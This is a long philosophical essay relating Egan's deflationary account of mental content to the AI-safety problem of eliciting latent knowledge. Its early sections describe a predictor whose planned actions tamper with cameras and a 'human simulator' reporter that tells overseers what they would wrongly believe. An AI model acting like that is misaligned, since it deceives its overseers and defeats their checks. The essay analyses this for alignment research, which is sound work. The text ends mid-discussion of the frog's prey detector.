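# Deflationary accounts of mental content and the question of what an AI model knows

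## What it means to ask a predictor what it knows

Philosophers who hold a deflationary account of mental content agree that sentences such as "this brain cell represents an edge" or "she believes that it is raining" are useful, but deny that their usefulness depends on a special relation between an inner state and what that state is about. AI safety researchers now rely on sentences of this sort when they ask what a trained model knows and look for ways to elicit that knowledge.

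The problem of getting a predictor to report what it knows is called eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described it for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. In their example, a model forecasts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planning program uses the forecasts to search for actions whose results look good. Some of those actions could tamper with the cameras so that the picture looks fine whatever has happened. A model that correctly forecasts the doctored picture seems to know about the tampering, because otherwise its forecast would have been wrong. But its output is only a video, which doesn't show the tampering. A fact may be hidden from one party and plain to another, so "latent" can mean different things. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, take it to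 mean hidden from whoever asks the questions.

### Two reporters with the same score

The *predictor* is the forecasting model. The *reporter* is an added output that takes the predictor's internal states and a plain-language question, and returns an answer. In ARC's running example, an automated vault guards a diamond, and the question is whether the diamond is still on its pedestal.

Nobody can reliably label the hard cases, because a person watching the video can't tell what happened in them. Christiano and colleagues therefore begin with the obvious plan of training the reporter to match a person's answers about simple actions by the vault, which the person can watch and label confidently. With luck, the reporter will keep giving right answers when the actions become too complicated for anyone to follow.

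At least two reporters would pass this training perfectly. One is the *direct translator*, which converts the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms. Suppose a person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country, while the predictor keeps track of what occupies each point in space. The direct translator searches the points for the diamond and picks the matching option. The other is the *human simulator*, which works out what a person would conclude from the action and the predicted video, and returns that conclusion.

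A little notation shows why the training data cannot separate the two. Write z for the predictor's internal state, a for the action and v for the predicted video. The direct translator computes some function T(z). The human simulator computes H(a, v), where H copies the way people reason from what they can see. If the training set contains only cases that the person got right, then on every example

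T(z) = H(a, v) = the person's label.

Both reporters have the same loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, so the labels don't favor either one. But if a thief takes the diamond and the video still looks normal, the direct translator's answer, T(z), is "no, the diamond is gone," while the human simulator's answer, H(a, v), is "yes, it's there." If the labels contain mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces them and the direct translator doesn't.

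Friedl and colleagues turned this worry into a theorem. They represent an agent's beliefs as a causal model Mᴬ, a network of variables with probabilities. An answer y to a question about a variable Y is honest when no other value is more probable by the agent's own lights:

Pr(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | what the agent observes), for every value ŷ,

with both probabilities taken from Mᴬ. They then prove that a training method which is indifferent among equally capable agents may produce one that simulates its evaluator. This holds even if the evaluator never errs during training, so long as it errs somewhere else. Their example is a model that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels. "Say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" fit the labels equally well until somebody submits a bug too subtle for the engineer. The theorem establishes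 a risk and leaves open how often it comes true. It also concerns methods that depend only on behavior, so a method that inspects a model's internals falls outside it.

The proof relies heavily on the assumption that the agent's model contains the same variables as the true model of the environment, so a question about the diamond always corresponds to a variable that has a value in the agent's model. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that they set aside questions about variables with no counterpart in the agent's model, and they wonder what an honest answer to such a question would be. These questions are the hard case, and when ARC announced the 2021 report, it named the mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

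Experiments can avoid the question of what counts as the thing a model knows when the experimenters choose that thing in advance. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a language model to give hints about a secret word they had chosen without ever stating it, then tried to get the word out. Methods that used only the model's inputs and outputs succeeded, and so did methods that read its internal activity. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which proposes training a language model under many grades of oversight, still uses the older terms "direct translator" and "human simulator" to introduce the problem of eliciting a model's knowledge.

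### Builder, breaker and the worst case

ARC's researchers test ideas on paper, in a game with two roles. The builder proposes a training method, and the breaker describes a predictor on which it might fail. The builder then says what a good reporter would do with that predictor, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that the method could produce instead. The builder can argue that the breaker's scenario is inconsistent or far-fetched, but if that argument fails, the builder needs a new method. The plan of training on easy questions fails in the first round because it could produce the human simulator.

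Under the worst-case requirement, a method must make the reporter's answers reflect what the predictor knows for every predictor that training could plausibly produce. If the method fails for one such predictor, even an unlikely one, it doesn't meet the requirement. Christiano and colleagues phrase this requirement as "no matter how SGD shapes its mind internally," where SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual algorithm for adjusting a network's weights.

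They ask for a worst-case solution because they fear that a method that works for AI at roughly human level could break down soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to find another. More cameras, for instance, might help for a while, until the system finds plans that fool all of them. They also suspect that the worst case might be easier to work on than the practical one, because researchers can try many simplified examples on paper in the time one experiment takes. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution is possible at perhaps 50 percent.

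A requirement that covers every plausible predictor, including ones that divide up the world as no person does, rests on the philosophical assumption that each of them knows something definite. An engineer who only wants a reporter that usually works on ordinary models can avoid this assumption and leave the word "knows" vague.

### What ARC means by "know"

In 2021, ARC hoped to avoid settling what knowledge is. Christiano and colleagues list as one advantage of their approach that researchers need not "get hung up on thorny philosophical questions about the nature of knowledge." But their formal problem statement still depends on the concept. A solution must supply a version of the original model that can also answer questions, runs in similar time, and does its original job about as well. Most importantly, this version must never give an answer A that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse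 than some other answer A′.

"We don't pretend to have a formal definition," they write of knowledge, and they leave the last word to human judgment. What they offer is a list of features that a convincing counterexample would have. Here the model has given answer A to a question Q, and A′ was the better answer:

1. Q is plainly about something in the world, call it Z, and has one natural reading both on this input and in the relevant training examples.
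2. A and A′ are far apart, further than uncertainty or vagueness could account for.
3. Z has observable effects, and people roughly understand them.
4. The model has a full grasp of how people use the relevant words. It can predict what they would say about Z, even in hypothetical cases, and would answer Q correctly wherever people could work out Z for themselves, if that lowered its loss.
5. Z matters to the loss: had Z been different, different outputs would have scored well.
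6. Some feature of the model's computation correlates robustly with Z, and that correlation is a cause of the model's lower loss.
7. On this particular input, the outputs score much better in the real world, where A′ is right, than they would in a counterfactual world where A is better, and the feature from item 6 is responsible.

Together these "strongly suggest" that the model knew. Christiano and colleagues do not treat them as necessary, and they allow that a case could meet all of them and still leave people doubting that the model knew. They also consider only failures that nobody would dispute, which keeps most of the vagueness out of their examples.

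The list has an unacknowledged division. Items 5 to 7 concern causes and correlations, which an outsider could in principle check by examining the model and its surroundings. But Z, the correlated thing, comes from the question, in item 1. When a person asks about the diamond, the criteria test whether some inner feature tracks the diamond and is useful because it does. They do not test whether the diamond is the only or best thing to name as what that feature tracks.

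By the end of 2022 ARC had changed its approach. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (paulfchristiano 2022), Paul Christiano wrote that "we've given up on the easy outs" and that he and his colleagues were now trying to define what it is for something to happen for the typical reason. The key idea is a mechanistic explanation, which shows how a model's weights, run on a given range of inputs, produce a pattern in its predictions. For example, if a model keeps predicting that a diamond will stay put from one video frame to the next, a mechanistic explanation would show how the weights produce that prediction, without appealing to the fact that training fitted the model to a world in which diamonds stay put.

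ARC hopes to build such explanations out of *heuristic arguments*, which fall short of proof and which further considerations can overturn. A talk titled *Heuristic Arguments* defines the term as a formal mechanistic explanation of why a model performs so well on a set of data. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides the remaining work into making the notion precise, finding explanations for important behaviors, and checking whether a particular explanation accounts for a particular instance of a behavior. It considers the plan most likely to fail at finding the explanations.

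In the discussion below his post, paulfchristiano says that the plan also depends on a "fuzzier philosophical claim." The claim is that if all the small heuristic arguments that explain the model's behavior on the training set also apply to a new input, then on that input the model "doesn't know that something weird is happening."

That claim implies that whenever the model knows something is off, at least one small argument covers the training behavior but not the new input. This condition is necessary for such knowledge, but the claim does not establish that it is sufficient, and Christiano lists avoiding false positives among the problems still to solve. The condition also applies only to knowing that something is abnormal, and does not identify which fact the model knows.

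Ramana Kumar, another commenter, read the proposal as a stronger claim, in which ARC defines "the predictor knows P" to mean that some mechanistic explanation of the outputs starts from P in the predictor's model of the world. He objected that this makes the approach unfalsifiable. A counterexample would need a predictor that knows the diamond is unsafe while the usual explanation for safe-looking predictions still applies, and the definition rules that out. paulfchristiano replied that researchers can look for cases where a model intuitively knows the difference between two mechanisms but no heuristic argument separates them. They can also look directly for a model that carries out a complex plan to tamper with sensors when no argument distinguishes this from the normal case. Once the methods exist, researchers can try them on real examples of tampering and of backdoors, which are hidden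 triggers that someone has trained into a model. He called "know" an "intuitive waypoint" that ARC could skip if it caused trouble.

The reply answers the charge of unfalsifiability, but it is less help to anyone who wants to keep the word "knows". The stronger idea, which we can call explanation-based knowledge, is that whatever explains a model's predictions settles what the model knows. Kumar's wording places P in the predictor's model of the world from the start. But Christiano says in the same exchange that he does not expect heuristic explanations to explain things in terms of humans' models. They trace which activations go together and why, so explanation-based knowledge still needs a way to get from those activations to a P that a person could ask about.

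### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish between a *vehicle* and its *content*. The vehicle is the physical state or structure inside a system that carries the content and has causal effects, such as a column of mercury, a group of firing neurons or a pattern of activations in a network. The content is what the vehicle represents, and so the condition under which it is accurate. A mercury column eight centimeters high can be right or wrong only when read as representing something, such as that the room is at 20 degrees. Similarly, a pattern of activations can be mistaken only as a representation of something, for instance that the diamond is on its pedestal.

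An explanation in terms of weights and activations describes the vehicles of content, while a claim about what a model knows must specify the content itself. Christiano and colleagues come close to this difficulty in a footnote on the direct translator. They suppose that the predictor's variables have some "real" correspondence to reality, that human concepts have one too, and that translation uses functions to connect the two. They admit, "We have no precise way to specify what these functions should do."

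In her Brains Blog precis of *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025), the philosopher Frances Egan denies that calling a state a representation presupposes any special relation of this kind. On her account, the explanation comes from the function a mechanism computes, its inner structure and its correlations with the environment. Statements about what its states represent are a *gloss*, an informal description chosen partly to suit a purpose. In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Mace and Roskies describe the position as realism about vehicles combined with a pragmatic view of content.

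If Egan is right, the correspondence that ARC needs may come down to correlation, and a single state can correlate with many things. In a vault where nothing has gone wrong, a state that correlates with the diamond's presence also correlates with the presence of a hard, bright stone and with a certain pattern of light reaching a lens. No published work seems to have applied her account to the worst-case requirement, so critics have not yet tested the argument that connects them.

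### Whose interests, and what they change

Philosophers have tied knowledge to people's interests in several ways, most of which are not relevant here. Suppose a woman remembers that her bank opens on Saturdays. On an ordinary Friday, most people would agree that she knows it will be open tomorrow. If a large payment depends on it, many people hesitate to say she knows, though her memory is no worse.

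Jason Stanley, in *Knowledge And Practical Interests*, takes the hesitation at face value and argues that whether a person knows something depends partly on how much is at stake for that person at the time. Brian Weatherson (2024) defends a related view in which long odds play the role that high stakes play in Stanley's. He writes that he knows what he had for breakfast but would not bet on it at a billion to one. Keith DeRose, whose bank cases McKenna cites, is a contextualist. According to the review of Stanley's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, contextualists tie knowledge to the standards in play in the conversation of whoever attributes it, while Stanley ties it to the practical interests of the person who has it. The two views differ when someone with nothing to lose talks about someone with a great deal to lose.

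All of these views hold the proposition fixed as "the bank will be open on Saturday", and interests determine how good the woman's position has to be before she counts as knowing it. On Egan's account, the explainer's purpose helps determine *which* proposition a state is about, before anyone asks whether the evidence for it is strong enough. Even if a predictor had flawless evidence, nothing at stake and an evaluator with very lax standards, the question of what its inner state is about would still be open. Only this dependence on the explainer's purpose threatens the worst-case requirement in the way at issue.

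When we attribute content to a vehicle relative to a purpose, we choose among the contents that its correlations with the world support. No purpose would justify reading the vault predictor's diamond state as a report on the price of wheat. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, a review of Egan's book, objects that some attributions of content are better than others, depending on how the mechanism works, in what system and in what surroundings. Egan can grant much of that. In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan calls the features of the world with which a vehicle correlates "objective determinants of content," and stating the correlations is part of the scientific theory itself.

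An attribution of content can be relative to an explainer's choices and still be true. Egan compares content to measurement. People chose the Celsius scale, but whether a room is at 20 degrees on that scale depends on the room. Likewise, once an explainer has assigned a content to a state, the mechanism and its surroundings determine whether the state is accurate.

The comparison fails in one respect, because Celsius and Fahrenheit readings convert into each other and contents do not. The two scales therefore never disagree about which of two rooms is warmer. But if a glass copy is on the pedestal instead of the diamond, a state read as "the diamond is there" is wrong, while the same state read as "light of the usual pattern is reaching the lens" is accurate. Orlandi also finds the choice of a temperature scale more arbitrary than the choice of which belief to ascribe to someone. For ELK,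 the choice of content determines which states count as mistakes, and therefore which of a reporter's answers count as honest.

The worst-case requirement is that the reporter must report what the predictor knows, for every predictor that training could plausibly produce. If the full explanation of a predictor's outputs mentions only computations, structures and correlations, and these have a particular content only relative to a purpose, then the explanation alone does not determine what the predictor knows. Either the requirement has to specify a purpose along with the question, or something in the predictor and its surroundings has to determine a single content independently of any purpose.

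## An adding device and an edge filter: explaining with mathematical functions

Egan claims that a full explanation can leave out what inner states are about. This is easiest to judge with a machine whose workings nobody disputes, and her usual example is a device that adds.

Such a device contains physical states that cause other physical states, but no numbers. In the 2020 chapter *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, Egan connects these states to arithmetic with two mappings. The *realization function*, R, groups physical states into vehicles. The *interpretation function*, I, assigns a number to each vehicle.

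Suppose the device works with voltages. R might put every voltage between 1.9 and 2.1 into one group, s₂, and every voltage between 2.9 and 3.1 into another, s₃, because differences within a group don't affect what happens next. I then reads s₂ as 2 and s₃ as 3. If an s₂ voltage on one input and an s₃ voltage on the other cause an output of about 5 volts, the device has gone from states read as 2 and 3 to a state read as 5. It computes addition if this holds generally, so that whenever states p₁ and p₂ together cause state p₃,

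I(R(p₃)) = I(R(p₁)) + I(R(p₂)).

Egan (2017), in *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms*, argues that such a description can explain something even before anyone knows the circuitry. A theorist can use it to predict the output for untried inputs, using mathematics that was already well understood before it was applied to the device. A pocket calculator and a human brain very probably add by different methods and with different parts, yet the same description fits both. Egan holds that the calculator literally adds, even though its display can show only some of the infinitely many numbers that can be added. The planets, by contrast, move as Kepler's laws describe but do not compute those laws, because the solar system has no cognitive capacity that a computation would help to explain.

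The mapping also lets us call the calculator's outputs right or wrong. If someone drops the calculator in water, the states read as 53 and 47 may cause a state read as 98. A description of the circuitry covers only which state followed which, and Egan accepts that this alone doesn't support talk of mistakes. The state read as 98 is a wrong answer only under the mapping to addition. So even an arithmetic error depends on an interpretation, whether or not anyone has said what the numbers count or measure.

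### Marr's edge filter

Her other standard example comes from David Marr's 1982 theory of vision. Marr proposed that a mechanism early in visual processing takes the intensity of light at each point of the retinal image and computes a function called the Laplacian of a Gaussian:

F(x, y) = ∇²(G ∗ L)(x, y).

Here L(x, y) is the light intensity at the point (x, y), and G is a Gaussian, a bell-shaped curve. Convolution with G, written ∗, replaces each intensity with a weighted average of the intensities around it, in which nearby points count most. This slightly blurs the image. The Laplacian, ∇² = ∂²/∂x² + ∂²/∂y², adds the second derivatives of the blurred image in the x and y directions. A first derivative measures how steeply brightness rises or falls, and a second measures how fast that steepness changes.

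A single row of points, without the blurring, is enough to show the effect. Suppose the intensities are 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50, where a dark region meets a bright one. The second derivative at a point is approximately the sum of its two neighbors' intensities minus twice its own.

| Point | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 − 20 + 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 − 20 + 50 | 40 |
| 4 | 10 − 100 + 50 | −40 |
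| 5 | 50 − 100 + 50 | 0 |

The output is zero where the brightness is uniform, and it changes sign between points 3 and 4, where dark meets bright. Marr and Ellen Hildreth's model of edge detection locates edges at these sign changes, or *zero-crossings*. The model blurs the image because real images are noisy. A single speck of brightness 14 in a row of 10s gives outputs of 4, −8 and 4, which change sign twice although there is no edge. Widening the blur weakens the response to a speck faster than the response to a step in brightness.

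This arithmetic is not specific to light. The same six numbers could be sound pressures, and then the sign change would mark a sudden increase in loudness. Egan (2013), in *How to think about mental content*, finds it plausible that each of the senses has such a filter. She points out that the mechanism would compute the same function in an auditory system, in a brain in a vat, or in a world where light behaved differently, so she leaves "edge" out of the description that defines the mechanism. The same paper treats reaching for a cup as vector subtraction. If the hand is at (2, 1) and the cup at (5, 3), the brain needs the difference, (3, 2). A mariner who knows where the ship and a buried treasure lie relative to the home port can find the course to the treasure by the same subtraction.

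Orlandi doubts that a visual filter and an auditory one would have states of the same kind, since a state's purpose may help determine what kind of state it is. An aneroid barometer, which measures air pressure, can serve as an altimeter or a tire gauge. But the example also helps Egan. The mechanism is the same in both uses, and it is enough to explain why the needle moves. To explain why a pilot can rely on the reading, we also need to know that air pressure falls with height. Egan's account allows for such facts about the surroundings.

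### The theory proper and the gloss

Egan calls the part of a theory that does the explaining the *theory proper*. For the edge filter, it would contain:

- the function computed, here the Laplacian of a Gaussian;
- the algorithm, a step-by-step method such as blurring first and then applying the weights;
- the structures and processes that carry out the algorithm, and eventually the nerve cells that realize them;
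- the *ecological component*, which states general facts about the normal environment, especially reliable correlations between inner states and outside conditions.

The ecological component explains much of what one might expect content to explain. In our world, sharp changes in intensity that show up at several scales of blurring usually come from physical boundaries, where there is a change in depth, surface angle, lighting or how much light a surface reflects. That is why computing this particular function helps an animal see.

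Shimon Ullman's theory of how people see the shape of a moving object is an even clearer case for Egan. From three views of four points that don't all lie in one plane, the mechanism calculates the only rigid arrangement that fits all the views. This works only because most objects keep their shape as they move. The theory has to include this fact, but it doesn't need any inner state to represent rigidity.

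The numbers or vectors that the interpretation function assigns are *mathematical content*. Content about things in the environment, such as an edge, is *cognitive content*, which Egan puts in the gloss. Researchers start with a capacity described in terms of content, such as seeing where things are, and a gloss such as "this structure represents an edge" connects the equations to that capacity. The gloss also helps people follow a complicated system by naming the causes and effects that matter. Early in an investigation, it can stand in for a mechanism that nobody has worked out yet, as when a theorist calls a still undescribed structure an EDGE.

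With a gloss, theorists can also assess states for accuracy. If pressure on the eyeball produces a state that theorists read as "edge," the state is a mistake under that reading. Without the gloss, they could still say that the state occurred without its normal cause, but not that it was false. In her summary of the 2025 book, Egan says that mental states have meaning and accuracy conditions only relative to a gloss.

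The book denies that there is a special relation between a mental state and what it is about, and it adds two general claims. The first is that content isn't essential to a mental state, so the same kind of state could have had a different content or none. The second is that people always attribute content for pragmatic reasons, to describe features of the mind that do not themselves involve content.

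The claim that content isn't essential contradicts Jerry Fodor, who held that a state with a different content would be a different kind of state. Egan also rejects Noam Chomsky's view that "representing an edge" is just a loose, convenient way of sorting structures by their role in processing. Egan says this is like keeping the adder's vehicles and removing the numbers. Chomsky then can't distinguish representations from the other intermediate states of an intelligent system. He also can't connect the theory to the capacities it was supposed to explain, because people describe those capacities in terms of content.

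### Where mathematical content belongs

Egan's earlier papers give mathematical content a more secure place than her summary of the book does. In the 2013 paper, the canonical description of a mechanism is the mathematical one, which identifies what kind of mechanism it is. In *Representationalism Defended*, Matthen read her as saying that theories of mental content should include only mathematical content and treat cognitive content as a gloss. Egan replied in *Explaining Representation* that her view is committed to two kinds of content.

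The 2020 chapter still counts mathematical content as part of specifying the function, but it uses the interpretation function for both kinds of content. For the adder, the interpretation function assigns numbers. In a later example, it assigns the content "fly" to a state in a frog, partly on pragmatic grounds.

In her summary of the book, Egan says there is "little point in asking whether the structures really represent specific vectors." Saying that they do just follows from describing the mechanism as subtracting vectors. She adds that this way of speaking "has a pragmatic rationale, as does all content attribution on the deflationary view."

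So her position on sentences such as "this state represents 53" has shifted, at least in emphasis. She still holds that the device's causal organization makes "this device adds" true. According to Orlandi, the book also applies her comparison with measurement here, treating an object's mass as real and the 7 in "seven grams" as only its "numerical representative." Orlandi wonders whether mathematical content should be called content at all.

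Egan could probably give up the word without much loss. The pragmatic rationale for mathematical content is also narrower than the one for cognitive content, because mathematical content is always assigned to capture how the device is organized. But if the numbers are just a way of describing that organization, the organization has to determine which function the device computes, and several critics doubt that it can.

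### One circuit, two gates

Michael Kirchhoff, who wrote *The Idealized Mind* (2025), raises the doubt in *Author's Reply to Frances Egan* and the discussion below it. He first objects that no brain computes the Laplacian of a Gaussian. Mathematicians define that function for smooth, noise-free inputs that extend without limit, and neurons don't receive such inputs. Similarly, the ideal gas law assumes that molecules exert no forces on one another, but people who use it don't conclude that this is true of real gases.

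Egan answers that noise and other idealizations don't prevent a device from literally adding. She asks what computing a function could be, beyond having a causal organization that someone can interpret as computing it: "We can't somehow force the mathematics into the world." This is a good answer to the point about idealization, which would otherwise imply that pocket calculators don't add either. But Kirchhoff also says that a system may have many possible interpretations, only some of them correct, and Egan's answer doesn't include a way to pick out the correct ones.

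A simple circuit shows the problem. It has two inputs and one output, each at either a high or a low voltage. The output is low when both inputs are low, and otherwise it is high. We can describe the circuit this way without first deciding which voltage stands for 1.

| Input voltages | Output voltage | Reading with high = 1 | Reading with low = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
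| low, high | high | 0, 1 → 1 | 1, 0 → 0 |
| high, low | high | 1, 0 → 1 | 0, 1 → 0 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

If high is 1, the circuit outputs 1 whenever at least one input is 1, so it is an OR gate. If low is 1, the same circuit outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it is an AND gate. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir cites Ned Block and Mark Sprevak for this example of *computational indeterminacy* and uses it to question Egan's separation of computation from content.

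Shagrir imagines connecting the circuit to two pressure sensors and a mechanical arm in two different ways. In the first arrangement, a pressed sensor sends a high voltage, and a high output moves the arm. The arm moves if either sensor is pressed, and a sensible explanation is that the circuit computes OR. In the second arrangement, a pressed sensor sends a low voltage, and a low output moves the arm. The arm now moves only if both sensors are pressed, and the natural explanation is that the circuit computes AND.

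The circuit is the same in both arrangements, so something outside it must determine which explanation is right. Shagrir argues that the voltages represent the presence or absence of pressure, and that this content determines which function the circuit computes. In that case, a theorist would need content about the environment to say what a system computes, and the theory proper would depend on the gloss. He adds that if a theory doesn't distinguish AND from OR, mathematical content is only a gloss too.

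Egan replies, in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, that the two arrangements differ in which voltages the circuit receives. That is a causal fact, which one can state without saying that anything represents pressure. She says that once the theorist has specified how the circuit behaves at each voltage, its computational description is fully determinate.

She is right that the wiring explains why each arm moves. But the voltages in the table are the same in both arrangements, so they alone can't determine whether the circuit computes AND or OR. To choose, she has to include the sensors and the motor, and even those may not be enough, because, as Shagrir notes, the indeterminacy can extend to the entire system. Some philosophers therefore look to the system's environment to settle the matter.

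Still, this indeterminacy is fairly harmless. Suppose both inputs are low and a fault makes the output high. If high is 1, the circuit has turned inputs of 0 and 0 into an output of 1, which is wrong for OR. If low is 1, it has turned inputs of 1 and 1 into an output of 0, which is wrong for AND. The same runs are always mistakes on both readings, because each reading is a relabeling of the other, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit are different labels for the same temperatures.

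Shagrir says the realization function is also indeterminate, because a theorist can group the same physical states into vehicles in different ways. This indeterminacy matters more. Suppose a circuit has three voltage ranges: low, middle and high. Two low inputs give a low output, two high inputs give a high one, and every other pair gives a middle one. If we group middle with high and call both 1, the circuit is an OR gate. If we group middle with low and call both 0, it is an AND gate, even though high still counts as 1.

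Whether the circuit has made a mistake in its logic can depend on how we group its states. Suppose a fault causes two middle inputs to produce a high output. If middle counts as 1, the circuit has gone from 1, 1 to 1, which is correct for OR, but if middle counts as 0, it has gone from 0, 0 to 1, which is wrong for AND.

Egan can appeal to causes here as well. If the motor starts at any middle or high voltage, those two ranges have the same effect on it, which is a good reason to group them together. If it starts only at a high voltage, the other grouping is better. But if the circuit drives two motors with different thresholds, both groupings describe something real about the system, and the one that matters depends on which motor we want to explain.

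### Presidents and altered pictures

In *Troubles with mathematical contents*, Facchin argues that mathematical content is no more determinate than the cognitive content Egan wants to keep out of the theory. An adder might accept the numbers 1 to 9 and give results from 2 to 18. We can also interpret its states as American presidents, in order of office. When the device goes from 7 and 9 to 16, it also goes from Jackson and Harrison to Lincoln. This mapping fits the device exactly as well as addition does.

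He also shows that adding circuitry doesn't remove the AND/OR problem. If an inverter follows the gate, the combined circuit is either a NAND gate or a NOR gate, depending on which state counts as true. Even when everyone agrees that the inverter computes negation, they can't tell from its behavior which of its two states means "true."

Facchin concludes that being interpretable in a certain way can't give a device determinate mathematical content, because too many interpretations are possible. Facchin also concludes that if the theorist's interests select one of them, mathematical content depends on human purposes just as cognitive content does. But if mathematical content belongs to the explanation itself, Egan can't set it aside as she does cognitive content.

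He also suspects that her account is circular: a device computes addition because its states represent numbers, and its states represent numbers because it computes addition. He thinks the main philosophical accounts of physical computation don't help her. Some assume the content she needs to explain. Others imply that every physical system computes something, or don't settle whether a device computes AND or OR.

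According to Shagrir, Egan answers in the book that deviant interpretations explain nothing. That seems right about the presidents interpretation, which works only because people have numbered the presidents, so anyone who uses it to predict the device's behavior is still doing addition. Exactly the same runs also count as mistakes under it as under the addition interpretation.

Egan's exchange with Kirchhoff suggests a way out of the circle. She says that a device has the capacity to add if its causal organization maps onto addition over enough inputs. We can then describe the device as representing numbers because it has that organization. Facchin sees advantages in this order of explanation, but he thinks no available theory of computation will then give the device's states determinate contents. He is probably right, but this matters less if Egan no longer needs the states to represent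 particular numbers.

His second objection comes from artificial neural networks. An *adversarial example* is an input, such as a picture, altered so slightly that people see no difference, yet a trained classifier confidently puts it in the wrong category. Engineers know what such a classifier computes, because they built it to turn a vector into probabilities over a set of labels, but the discovery of these examples still surprised them. Several networks with different weights and architectures often misclassify the same altered picture, so Facchin argues that the pattern of errors doesn't follow the networks' mathematical contents.

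He adds that the available explanations appeal to cognitive content. Zhou and Firestone, for instance, showed people altered pictures and asked them to guess which label a machine would choose, and people guessed correctly at well above chance. Zhou and Firestone suggested that the networks fail to distinguish things that look *like* something from things that look as if they *are* that thing. A plush tiger, for example, looks like a tiger but doesn't look as if it is one. Ilyas and colleagues proposed instead that classifiers rely on features that are useful for sorting ordinary pictures but unreliable after a small alteration.

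The objection is weaker than it looks, partly because Facchin counts a network's weights and biases among its mathematical contents. But on Egan's account, mathematical content consists of the arguments and values of the function computed, and two networks with different weights can compute nearly the same function, just as a calculator and a brain can both add. Knowing that a network turns vectors into probabilities also tells us very little about what it computes.

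The features that Ilyas and colleagues describe are patterns in pictures that correlate with the labels, and these correlations belong in the ecological component. Facchin replies that the errors persist when the training pictures change, but two sets of ordinary photographs can share many correlations. An explanation like Zhou and Firestone's would be harder for Egan to accommodate if it proved correct and nobody could restate it in terms of correlations.

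### Finding the vehicles

Egan's realism about vehicles separates her from someone who thinks that all talk of representation is merely useful. Mace and Roskies think she can't combine this realism with pragmatism about content, because scientists use content to find vehicles. An experimenter looks for neural activity that correlates with something of interest, such as the onset of a cue, and provisionally takes the activity to represent that thing.

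Later work may revise both the content and the vehicle. A researcher who began with a cell's firing rate as the vehicle may end up with the timing of its firing, or with a whole population of cells. Mace and Roskies argue that if content is this important in finding vehicles, Egan can't put it outside the theory. They expect her view to turn into either pragmatism or realism about both vehicles and content. Ramsey (2021) likewise argues in *Defending Representation Realism* that deflationary views either misdescribe scientific practice or collapse into realism or eliminativism, which denies that there are representations.

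In her reply, Egan agrees that finding vehicles requires looking for correlations and that a provisional content can guide the search. But she argues that what the experimenter varies isn't yet a content, and that content isn't an essential property of a vehicle just because it helped scientists discover it. She also separates theory from gloss because scientists want a theory to hold in circumstances where the original gloss wouldn't apply, such as when an edge filter receives sound. This reason doesn't depend on wanting to avoid hard questions about meaning.

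Mace and Roskies allow that a finished theory might describe the brain in purely causal terms, so their best evidence concerns how researchers arrive at that theory. Egan has the stronger argument here, because how researchers found a vehicle doesn't determine what makes it a vehicle.

Egan's own work includes a case where the choice of vehicle isn't arbitrary. People can hold their eyes still for twenty seconds or more in complete darkness, so the brain must keep track of where the eyes are pointing. In Sebastian Seung's model, a network in the brainstem integrates, or adds up, signals about the speed of eye movements to obtain a position. Egan explains that the state of the whole network encodes the position, and no smaller group of cells does. A researcher who treated single cells as the vehicles would miss how the mechanism works.

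It is less clear that causes can always determine how to sort states into kinds. *Review of Egan F. Deflating Mental Representation* (2025) asks how Egan sorts them and sees no stable position between using a state's intrinsic properties and using its surroundings. Her 2020 chapter sorts states by their causal role in processing, much as biologists group chemical structures together as genes because of their power to produce proteins. But the chapter counts only the causal structure "relevant for the exercise of a given cognitive capacity," so someone has to choose the capacity, as we had to choose a motor in the case of the three-range circuit.

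In a comment on Egan's summary of her book, a reader named Wolfgang presses this point. He argues that the theorist's interests shape the theory proper as well as the gloss, because the ecological component lists the correlations that matter to the explanation, and which ones matter depends on what the theorist wants to explain. Egan grants that "explanatory relevance is, in part, a pragmatic notion," and that theorists first describe the capacity in terms of content, but she denies that the final explanation must use those terms.

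Two theorists who study different capacities of one mechanism may list different correlations, and both lists may be correct. The theorists' interests determine which facts they report, but don't make those facts true. A claim about what an inner state represents needs more, because it has to single out one of the things the state correlates with.

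## The frog's prey detector: choosing among fly, food and small dark moving thing

A frog snaps its tongue at a passing fly when certain cells in its visual system fire. Lettvin, Maturana, McCulloch and Pitts studied these cells in 1959, and philosophers still disagree about what the firing represents. The cells fire in response to flies, food and small dark moving things, which in a pond are mostly the same objects. In *Content is pragmatic*, Egan (2020) names Kim Sterelny as a defender of "fly," Ruth Millikan of "frog food" and Karen Neander of "small dark moving thing."

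The answers differ when the frog snaps at something unusual. Suppose it snaps at each of these four objects, all of them small, dark and moving:

| Object | Read as "fly" | Read as "frog food" | Read as "small dark moving thing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary fly | accurate | accurate | accurate |
| A beetle that frogs can digest | mistake | accurate | accurate |
| A poisoned fly | accurate | mistake | accurate |
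| A bead on a thread | mistake | mistake | accurate |

In every row, the same cells fire and the frog shoots out its tongue. Whether it has made no mistakes or two, and which two, depends on whether we take the cells to represent flies, food or small dark moving things.

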